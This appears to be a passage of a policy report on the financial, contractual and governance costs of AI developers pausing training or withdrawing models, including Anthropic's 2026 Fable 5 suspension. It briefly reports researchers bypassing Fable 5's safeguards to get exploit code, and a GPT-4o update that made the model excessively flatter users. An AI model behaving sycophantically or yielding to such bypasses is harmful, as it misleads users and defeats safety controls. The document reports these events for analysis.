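The assumed 5 percent lift is the least certain number in the calculation. If the model raised revenue by 20 percent instead, each week of delay would cost $250 million. The loss could be larger for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 percent between the second and third quarters, or about 19 percent every six weeks. If all that growth depended on new models, and a pause delayed the whole series of models by six weeks, the company's revenue at any given time would be about 16 percent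 lower than without the pause. In a quarter when it had expected $25 billion, its revenue would be about $4 billion lower.

That is an extreme case, because much of Anthropic's growth comes from customers finding more uses for existing models, and the company expects its growth to slow. But the example helps explain why developers worry so much about delay. A few weeks' rent on idle machines is a known and limited sum, but nobody can predict how much business a late model will lose. The estimate also leaves out customers who switch to a rival during the delay and don't come back.

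Pausing all frontier research would cost more than pausing one run. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Research took roughly three-quarters of such spending in the first half of the year, if Zinner's total and Kahn's figure for customer service are comparable. At that rate, six weeks of research computing would cost about $3.3 billion. If 80 percent of it were redirected to equally valuable work, the company would waste about $660 million.

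### When fixed payments become a constraint

At first, a training pause doesn't reduce revenue, because customers keep using the existing models. Revenue can fall later if those models fall behind and customers leave, while the payments continue. Anthropic is exposed to this because its customers have committed to much less than it has. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reported. In June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, compared with the $70.7 billion that Anthropic must pay its suppliers in a single year.

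Anthropic's payments will also grow. After the first 12 months, its commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If it paused for long enough that revenue stopped growing, it could no longer pay for its computers from revenue, let alone pay its staff. The company told investors that to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

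According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic tries to limit this danger by basing its plans on a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, which it expects to exceed about nine times in ten. A company that can survive weak demand can also survive a pause that slows its growth by a similar amount. But the same safety margin can't cover both, so a pause would be much harder to afford if demand were already weak. Anthropic has also signed many of its largest contracts since Amodei's statement.

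Each new contract of this kind that a developer chooses to sign raises the cost of a long pause. A developer that took its promise to pause seriously could ask for a right to defer some capacity for safety reasons. This right might not be very expensive when computing is scarce, because the supplier could rent the deferred machines to someone else. It would be worth much more to the developer in a slump, but suppliers would be least willing to grant it then.

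### How long each company could hold out

Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30. In November it received, before costs, about $91.6 billion from its public share sale and $26.0 billion from a private sale to other companies (Anthropic, 2026). These sums total about $249.5 billion. Little of the money Anthropic has raised has gone to covering losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion, with positive cash flow in the first half of the year.

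A rough estimate of how long the money would last needs three assumptions:

- Anthropic makes all its committed payments, spread evenly within each period. That means $5.9 billion a month for the first year and $9.8 billion a month after that.
- Its other costs stay at their third-quarter level of about $1.9 billion a month, leaving out a one-off $2.0 billion charge that didn't involve cash.
- It raises no new money, and nobody demands early repayment of what it has borrowed.

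OpenAI doesn't publish its cash balance, so the table uses an invented figure of $100 billion. The company's operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That is about $3.6 billion a month, so each $10 billion in the bank would last less than three months. The table assumes that spending stays at the third-quarter level.

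| Revenue during the pause | Anthropic, with $249.5 billion | OpenAI, if it had $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter level | About 49 months | About 28 months |
| Falls by half | About 33 months | About 19 months |
| Stops entirely | About 25 months | About 14 months |

The Anthropic figures start from October 2026 and are probably cautious. They count employees' pay in shares as cash and leave out $14.8 billion of credit the company could still draw. They also allow for no cancellations, although the company could leave the SpaceX agreements in the spring. On the other hand, the even spread they use may be wrong, and a company would have to change course well before it ran out of money.

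The OpenAI figures are less reliable. Its published loss excludes employees' share-based pay, which reached $2.6 billion in the quarter, and an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI's revenue also rose by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. A pause that stopped this growth would remove OpenAI's best prospect of closing the gap between its revenue and its spending. If its computing bills are due to rise as steeply as Anthropic's, its money would run out sooner than the table suggests.

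Anthropic could therefore comfortably afford a pause of several months, and even a year of flat revenue would use only about a tenth of its cash. Its computing contracts would not be a credible reason to refuse a six-week pause. OpenAI might also manage six weeks easily, since it has already halted some of its training twice. But it loses money even without a pause, so a pause of a year or more would probably require investors to keep funding a company that had stopped improving its product.

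## Investors, lenders and partners

Frontier developers depend on other companies for investment, chips, loans and sales. Few of these companies have a legal right to stop a pause. Most of their power comes from what they can withhold later, such as new funding or good terms on the next contract.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to tie money directly to how capable OpenAI's models had become, through a term that became known as the AGI clause. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) goes back to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial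 rights to OpenAI's technology.

The charter's definition of AGI was too vague to settle a dispute over something so valuable. A 2023 agreement between the companies reportedly defined AGI instead as systems able to earn the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Profit is a poor guide to danger, since a model could be very good at hacking without earning nearly that much.

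In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They confirmed in February 2026 that the definition and the process hadn't changed, then dropped the arrangement two months later. The current terms come from an amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

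| | From October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive until the panel verified AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verified AGI | The same share through 2030, up to an undisclosed total |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| Sales through other clouds | Limited until the panel verified AGI | Allowed, though products normally reach Microsoft's cloud first |

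Under the October 2025 terms, holding back a very capable model could have been expensive for OpenAI. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $40 billion a year. If it paid Microsoft 20 percent of all that revenue, a halt that postponed the panel's decision by a year would have cost it another $8 billion. Microsoft would also have kept its exclusive rights for longer.

The clause also gave both companies a financial interest in how people interpreted safety evidence. A test showing that a model could outperform people at most work would have been both evidence of AGI and a reason for caution. OpenAI stood to gain, and Microsoft to lose, if the panel accepted such a result.

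Declaring AGI no longer changes what OpenAI or Microsoft pays, so OpenAI no longer faces a contractual penalty for delaying it. A long pause would still leave Microsoft with fewer new OpenAI models to use before its license expires in 2032. Microsoft would also receive less money if the pause reduced OpenAI's revenue, unless the payments were going to reach their limit anyway.

The published terms of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft don't cover a safety pause. They don't require OpenAI to deliver new models on a schedule, so it could probably halt training without breaking the agreement. They also don't specify whether Microsoft could keep offering a model that OpenAI had withdrawn. The full contract isn't public and may cover both points.

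### Money that arrives in stages

Investors often pay part of the money at the start and the rest when the company reaches agreed targets. A pause that delays a target also delays the money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes such arrangements in the contracts attached to Anthropic's S-1. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to meeting them.

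A training pause of a few weeks would probably not affect either arrangement, but a long one could make Anthropic miss a revenue target when it needed the money most. Still, $30 billion is only about an eighth of the cash Anthropic had available in November.

OpenAI has less room for such a delay. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI planned to buy a large amount of capacity on Amazon's AI chips. Amazon said in February that it would pay $15 billion first and the other $35 billion once certain conditions were met. That $35 billion would cover nearly ten months of OpenAI's losses at their third-quarter rate. If a pause held up a payment of that size, OpenAI might have to resume training or find the money elsewhere.

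Partners' money can also make a pause easier. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of cash rent on chips. Anthropic could keep those chips through a pause without using its cash. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so $10 billion of notes would grow in a year to $10.93 billion at the lower rate and $11.36 billion at the higher one. A pause alone probably wouldn't trigger the higher rate as long as Anthropic kept to the contract's other terms.

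### Loans against data centers

Lenders are usually less directly involved in the decision to pause. The borrower is often a separate company that owns the building or the chips and repays its loan from the developer's rent. The loan agreement usually contains covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will run its finances. A common covenant requires the borrower's income to exceed its debt payments by a set margin. If the borrower breaks a covenant, the lenders can typically refuse further loans or demand early repayment.

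A developer that stops training but pays its rent on time shouldn't cause the data center's owner to breach its loan covenant, because the owner's income stays the same. Deferring rent could cause a breach. Suppose the owner receives $130 million a month in rent and owes its lenders $100 million a month. Its income is 1.3 times its debt payments, and the covenant requires at least 1.2. If the owner let the developer defer a tenth of the rent, its income would fall to $117 million, or 1.17 times its debt payments. The owner would then be in breach, even though it could still pay its lenders in full.

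A supplier that wants to help a developer through a pause might therefore need its lenders' permission. Most of these loan agreements are private, so it's hard to know how often this would happen. The safest time to settle this is before the supplier borrows, when it can set the covenant low enough to allow a deferral.

Lenders can also respond to a pause by charging more for the next loan. In July 2025, CoreWeave announced a $2.6 billion loan to pay for equipment for its contract with OpenAI. If a pause made lenders doubt that OpenAI would keep paying CoreWeave, they would charge CoreWeave more for such loans, and CoreWeave would probably pass on some of the cost.

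### Partners with several roles

The largest outside companies invest in AI developers, supply them and sell their products. Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic by October, and Google had an option to buy another $10 billion of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Sales through cloud companies' online marketplaces made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue, or about $7.8 billion, in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. In November 2025, Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic also uses, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.

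| Company | Roles | What a long pause could cost it | What it would keep or gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Invests in Anthropic, supplies its computing and sells its models | Value of its stake; sales of new models | Payments for reserved capacity |
| Google | The same roles, and it builds rival models | Value of its stake; sales of new models | Payments for capacity; a chance to catch up or pull ahead |
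| Microsoft | Major shareholder in OpenAI; supplier to OpenAI and Anthropic; sells both companies' models | Value of its stakes; revenue share from OpenAI | Sales of the other developer's models |
| Nvidia | Invests in Anthropic and supplies chips to most of the industry | Value of its stake; some future orders | Sales to other developers |

Companies that hold stakes in a developer would record a fall in its value in their own accounts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* that Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. A pause that lowered Anthropic's value could turn such a gain into a loss. The size of that loss is hard to predict because valuations can vary widely. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Adding it Up* that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7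 billion.

Anthropic's business partners get little formal power over a pause from their shares. They mainly hold Class N stock, which carries no votes except where the law requires them, and Amazon's contract caps its stake at 12 percent. They have more commercial power, because a cloud company can promote another developer's models to its customers, and Anthropic would find it hard to replace nearly half its revenue quickly. But a partner that has invested billions has reason to help the developer survive, and it would suffer too if a dangerous model caused a disaster or provoked a ban.

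### Who can insist on a pause

Directors of an ordinary company can usually defend a short pause by arguing that an accident would cost shareholders more. They would find it harder to defend a long pause that protected the public but made the company much less valuable. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. This legal form gives directors more freedom because they can pursue a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' profits (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

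Anthropic tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of others materially affected by its conduct, and its public benefit purpose. Delaware law leaves that balance largely to the company's directors. A court will generally uphold their decision if they were informed and had no personal stake in it, and if a person of sound judgment could approve of it. This gives similar protection to a board that pauses and one that carries on.

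Shareholders of a listed benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance profit against other interests if together they own the lesser of 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth. At Anthropic's closing price on November 30, $2 million would buy about 18,800 shares. Shareholders who meet the threshold could sue over either safety or lost profit. Members of the public can't sue on this ground, although they would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

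Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. Anthropic expects it to make sure, for example, that leaders have reason to test models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first, but not to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. The Trust has no general power to order a pause, so if management refused to stop, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

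The Trust has a direct say in one important case. The company's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. But if their argument relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). That claim is the third view's reason for not stopping, so the trustees can challenge the excuse that a company in a close race is most likely to use.

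How independent the Trust would be in practice is less certain. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found in October that one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. The vacancy removed the Trust's majority, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust's rules as largely undisclosed. Anthropic published the trust agreement with its S-1 a few days later. To sue to enforce it, outside shareholders must hold at least 10 percent of a defined group of voting shares for a year and keep them until the lawsuit ends. Nobody who first bought shares when the company listed can meet that condition before November 2027.

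The founders together control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, though not on the directors whom the Trust elects. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Under this structure, investors can't force a pause or vote the founders out over one, though they can sell their shares.

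OpenAI's rules are stricter on paper than Anthropic's. When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, the conditions covered its Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the business. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, whereas Anthropic's directors have to balance their company's mission with shareholders' financial interests.

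The committee's stated power to halt covers releases, and it isn't clear that the committee could also stop a model in training. A government can also agree to relax conditions it imposed. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, a critic quoted in Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask for changes.

The authority to stop isn't much use if stopping would cause a financial crisis. Sharma proposes that before approving any launch, boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay. The exercise would show which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to its cash, forecasts and executive pay. He also wants anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release.

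### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic warned investors about both the danger of its technology and the cost of being careful with it. In its S-1, the company mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that people inside the company share this concern, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Without enough insurance, the company and its shareholders would bear more of the loss, which gives them a financial reason to want dangerous work to stop.

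According to Anthropic's IPO filing, the company tests each model before release for abilities that could help hackers, and may delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use depending on the results. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the filing also warns that the company's views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

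Investors can sue if a prospectus misstates or omits important facts, so a company that has warned them that it may delay models is better protected when it does. Such warnings are less useful for making a company pause because, like Anthropic's promise to "strongly consider" pausing, they don't say when it must.

Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He took the filing to mean that the company would accept outside evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also reported that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A long pause would stop some of the research that plan depends on.

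A month later, Anthropic did slow down alone. Along with delaying pretraining, it said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. These steps were modest, and Amodei called them experiments, but they went further than Mowshowitz had expected based on the filing.

A stock market listing also makes a pause harder to hide. If a pause affects a listed company's results, the company will have to explain the change in its quarterly reports. But quarterly results give managers a reason to avoid a delay that would make them miss a forecast.

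### How investors reacted

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 and announced the pretraining delay on November 30. The shares had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before the announcement. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that they rose by $14.57, or 15.9 percent, to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. Heath had guessed that investors would react strongly to a pause by a listed company. They did not sell in panic in this case, so the fear that any voluntary delay would cause a crash now looks exaggerated.

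The rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists other steps Anthropic announced at the same time, including moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work and holding back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals. Investors may have welcomed those, or taken the delay as a sign the company felt comfortably ahead. Some may have thought the shares were cheap after their fall. The shares were up only about 8 percent in early trading, so roughly half the rise came later in the day, when other news could have influenced the price.

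The cost of a six-week delay is also too small to see in a price that moves this much. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, the higher estimate in the earlier example, $607 million, would be 0.06 percent of its value, or about 6 cents on a $92 share. Even the extreme estimate of $4 billion would come to 37 cents, and the shares rose by nearly 40 times that.

Economists try to isolate the effect of an announcement by subtracting the change they would have expected anyway:

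effect of the news = actual change in price − change expected from the wider market

If similar companies' shares had risen by 3 percent that day, for instance, the unexplained part would be about 12.9 percent. But Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before November 30, too few to establish how they normally move with the market. The method also can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of everything else in the announcement. Several pauses by listed companies, each announced without other major news, would be much better evidence.

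Investors had also bought these shares knowing that Anthropic might hold back a model. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's status as a benefit corporation could lead some of them to pay less. If the share price already allowed for occasional delays, a six-week delay would not surprise investors much, but a year-long pause would. The events of November 30 are weak evidence of how they would respond to a pause that long.

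When OpenAI announced its pause in August, some of its investors were disappointed that revenue had grown by only 18 percent between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, and wanted the company to catch up with Anthropic, 刘 reported. The pause can't have caused those results, because the quarter ended in June and OpenAI halted RL in late July, so the investors' disappointment isn't evidence of what they thought of the pause.

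Investors' impatience could matter in a long pause. OpenAI's investors can't sell as easily as shareholders in a listed company, but they can demand faster growth or a lower share price when OpenAI next asks them for money. Anthropic's public shareholders have less leverage because the company already has their money, although a low share price would make it more expensive to raise more money.

Amodei himself has remarked on how much capital is behind the opposition to slowing down. Much of it belongs to companies and investors that have no vote on whether a developer pauses but can set the price of its next chips, loans and shares.

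## Withdrawing a model that customers depend on

Withdrawing a model that customers already use stops their work at once, while a training pause mostly disrupts the developer's own work, and customers may not notice it for months. A software company may have built its product on the withdrawn model, and a bank may have spent months checking that the model handles its documents correctly.

The developer's engineers can easily switch a model off, but it is harder to deal with the effects on customers and how they respond to the developer afterwards.

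### Steps short of a full shutdown

A developer worried about a released model can choose among several measures. The milder ones disrupt fewer people but leave more of the danger in place.

| Measure | Who is affected | What danger remains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop accepting new users | People who haven't joined yet | Everything that existing users can do | OpenAI stopped selling new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions for about a month in late 2023, because demand was too high |
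| Switch off a tool or feature | People who use that feature | The model's other abilities | Google stopped its Gemini model from making pictures of people in February 2024, after complaints about inaccurate historical images, and began restoring the feature six months later |
| Go back to an older version | All users, usually mildly | Any fault that the older version shares | OpenAI began reversing an update to its GPT-4o model within four days in April 2025, because the update had made the model flatter users excessively |
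| Withdraw the model | Everyone who relies on it | Whatever the developer's other models can do | Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| Cut all access | Every customer | The developer's own use, and theft of the weights | OpenAI took ChatGPT offline for several hours in March 2023, after a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations |

The companies chose four of these five measures themselves, three of them because something had visibly gone wrong. Developers will therefore withdraw a product or feature when the fault is obvious and the interruption is short or limited. Google's interruption lasted longest, but its customers could still use the rest of Gemini.

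Going back to an older model is the most useful of these measures to prepare, because it lets customers keep working. Anthropic already does this on a small scale. When its filters block a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). To do this for every request, a developer would need enough computers running the older model. It would also need to be confident that the older model didn't have the same fault. A shared fault is more likely if both models came from the same pretraining run.

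### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to media reports cited by Fortune (2026), the finding reached the White House through Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors.

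The government's order, which was aimed at foreign nationals, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Blocking a country is easier, because a company can estimate where a request comes from. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks after an order from the country's privacy regulator.

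Access ended within hours. Anthropic posted its status notice at about 8:50 p.m., judging by the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), if its timestamp is in Coordinated Universal Time. About 36 minutes later, Amazon's cloud service told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The web-hosting company Netlify, which passes its customers' requests on to AI developers, reported early the next morning that requests to Fable 5 were failing. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify marked the incident as resolved on June 15, more than two weeks before the model came back.

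Many customers could switch to Opus 4.8, but switching took some work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to find every internal tool and outside vendor that could send requests to the withdrawn models. Some software automatically adopts the newest model, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without deciding to. The firm also warned that a company might need to review its policies, promises to clients and industry regulations before using a substitute. There is no public count of how many customers switched to another Anthropic model, moved to a rival or waited.

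The models came back in stages. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of "trusted" American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* that the group was expected to include more than 100 organizations, and that officials hadn't explained in detail how they were choosing them. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, probably because Anthropic and the government knew who would be using it. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products the next day, and customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer.

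To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing and a significant amount of computing power. Some of these burdens will continue long after the interruption, as with OpenAI's monitoring after its summer halt.

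Anthropic hasn't published how much revenue it lost. If Fable 5 would have raised revenue by 5 percent, as assumed earlier for a new model, 19 days without it cost about $170 million at Anthropic's July rate of sales. Total revenue still grew rapidly in the next quarter, so the company can't have lost many customers for good. The longer-term damage is harder to estimate. Fortune suggested that foreign customers might gradually switch to models made in their own countries. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that similar orders could follow and could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

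Withdrawing Fable 5 probably disrupted customers less than a typical withdrawal would, because the model had been on sale for only three days. Few customers had rebuilt their work around it, and most still had the tools they were using the week before. Withdrawing a model after a year would break many more products, and the developer might have switched off the older models by then.

The episode shows that a developer can remove a frontier model from worldwide use in an evening and survive. But Anthropic didn't choose to do so. It complied while objecting that a narrow way around the safeguards didn't justify recalling a product. It found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. It argued that applying the government's standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". If Anthropic was right about the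 evidence, it would have been reasonable not to withdraw the model voluntarily, so we can infer little from its objection about what it would do with a model it believed to be dangerous.

Anthropic has since been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a shared scale for judging such flaws. The scale scores how much ability a technique unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily someone could learn it. For the most severe cases, such as a technique that attackers are already using to devastate power grids, Anthropic says it will start putting "preliminary mitigations" in place immediately, but it doesn't say it will withdraw the model. A commitment to withdraw any model with a flaw above a published score, at least until the flaw is fixed, would be much firmer.

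### What the contracts allow

Developers retire old models all the time, and their contracts and policies provide for it. A safety withdrawal differs mainly in that there may be no time for notice. The standard terms and policies that the companies published in 2025 dealt with the two situations roughly as follows:

| Company | Normal notice | When it could act sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days before retiring a publicly released model | If supplying the service became illegal, or there was a risk to the service or an attack on it |
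| OpenAI | Varied by model; three months for a preview of GPT-4.5 | For legal reasons or security risks |
| Amazon's cloud | At least six months before retiring an AI model | If giving notice would create a security problem, be too burdensome or break the law |
| Google's cloud | Twelve months before ending a service or a major part of one | To comply with the law or deal with a serious security risk |

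A withdrawal ordered by a government, such as the one in June, easily fits these exceptions. It is less clear whether a voluntary one does, because a "risk to the service" most naturally means something like a hacking attack on the developer's computers, whereas a safety withdrawal might be meant to protect third parties from the model. The developer could argue that the notice period doesn't apply because a temporary suspension isn't a retirement, but that argument gets weaker the longer the suspension lasts.

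Even a customer that could prove a breach would probably recover little. Anthropic's terms excluded liability for losses caused by a permitted suspension, and both Anthropic and OpenAI generally capped damages at about what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. In its consumer terms, OpenAI promised to refund unused prepaid services if it discontinued them, but removing one model from ChatGPT while the subscription continued would not obviously qualify.

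Some business customers also have an uptime guarantee, which gives them credit if the service is unavailable for too long. A guarantee of 99.9 percent allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and 19 days is more than 600 times that. But these guarantees commonly exclude suspensions that the contract permits, and the credit can't exceed the customer's bill. If a company pays $50,000 a month for a model and earns $1 million a month from a product that depends on it, full credit for a lost month would cover a twentieth of its lost sales.

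Standard contracts are not much of an obstacle to withdrawing a model for safety reasons, though the largest customers may have negotiated stronger terms, which are usually private. A developer could remove most of the remaining doubt about its right to withdraw a model by adding a clause that lets it suspend any model it reasonably believes to be a serious danger to the public. The clause would be easy to add to new contracts, and customers would know in advance that they need a substitute. Developers are more likely to be deterred by the risk that customers who lose a model will take their next contract elsewhere.

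### Users who want the old model back

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day, with no warning to most users. Many complained that GPT-5 felt colder, and some compared losing GPT-4o to losing a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman said that paying subscribers would be able to choose GPT-4o again. Businesses that used GPT-4o through their own software kept access throughout.

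OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then, it said, only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing the model each day. With hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, that could still be several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The retirement was far easier because most users had got used to the replacement in the six months since its first attempt. A developer that withdraws a model for safety reasons can't wait for users to adjust.

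OpenAI didn't remove GPT-4o in August for safety reasons, so restoring it didn't reverse a safety decision. But families had begun suing OpenAI over suicides and other harm that they blamed on conversations with ChatGPT, and many of the complaints concerned GPT-4o. People can be most attached to a model for the same qualities that make it risky, so some of the users a withdrawal is meant to protect may protest the loudest.

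Anthropic faced a milder version of this pressure after Fable 5 returned. It had planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions only until July 7 and then charge for each use. Subscribers were already getting fewer free days than the company first offered, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*. After an online backlash, the company extended their access to July 12 (Android Authority, 2026). It then made Fable 5 a permanent part of its more expensive plans from July 20.

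Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed that last change to competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model when a rival's subscription included its best model. Anthropic had planned the restriction because it was short of computing capacity, and Willison wondered whether it would now have to cut back on training. Customers can therefore compete with research for the same chips, and in July Anthropic dropped the restriction to keep its customers.

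In both cases, the company reversed a commercial decision within days or weeks. A company would have a stronger reason to keep a dangerous model offline, and most users would probably accept a clear explanation, such as evidence that criminals were using the model. They would be harder to persuade if the evidence was technical or secret, or if the developer's own testers disagreed about it.

### Governments and other critical customers

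A government customer can be unusually hard to refuse. In February 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put national defense orders ahead of other work.

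After Anthropic refused, the president instead told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk to national security. The president gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase the models out, which suggests that even a buyer determined to leave couldn't do so immediately. The dispute was still affecting security agencies in June. According to a headline published alongside Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5.

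A developer could face the threat again in another form if it withdrew a model that the military relied on. Commerce Department rules under the Act let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A newly withdrawn model would probably not qualify, because the developer was recently selling it. A model that only the developer's staff had ever used would have a better chance. So the law may give a developer more freedom to hold back an unreleased model than to withdraw one already in use.

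Even a successful order would probably require the developer to serve the government but not to reopen the model to everyone. Whether the Act could force a company to run a model it considers dangerous is untested. The Pentagon has little leverage as a customer, since its 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.3 percent of a year's revenue at Anthropic's recent rate. Other government measures are a greater threat. Anthropic told investors that the ban and the supply-chain label might cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions," according to Business Standard.

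Hospitals, utilities and emergency services have less power over a developer, but a sudden withdrawal could do more harm there. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations. Losing an AI model would usually be less disruptive, since the computers would still work. A doctor whose AI note-taker stops can write notes by hand and see fewer patients that day. The danger is greater when a hospital relies entirely on a model for a task such as sorting urgent messages and no longer has the staff to do it.

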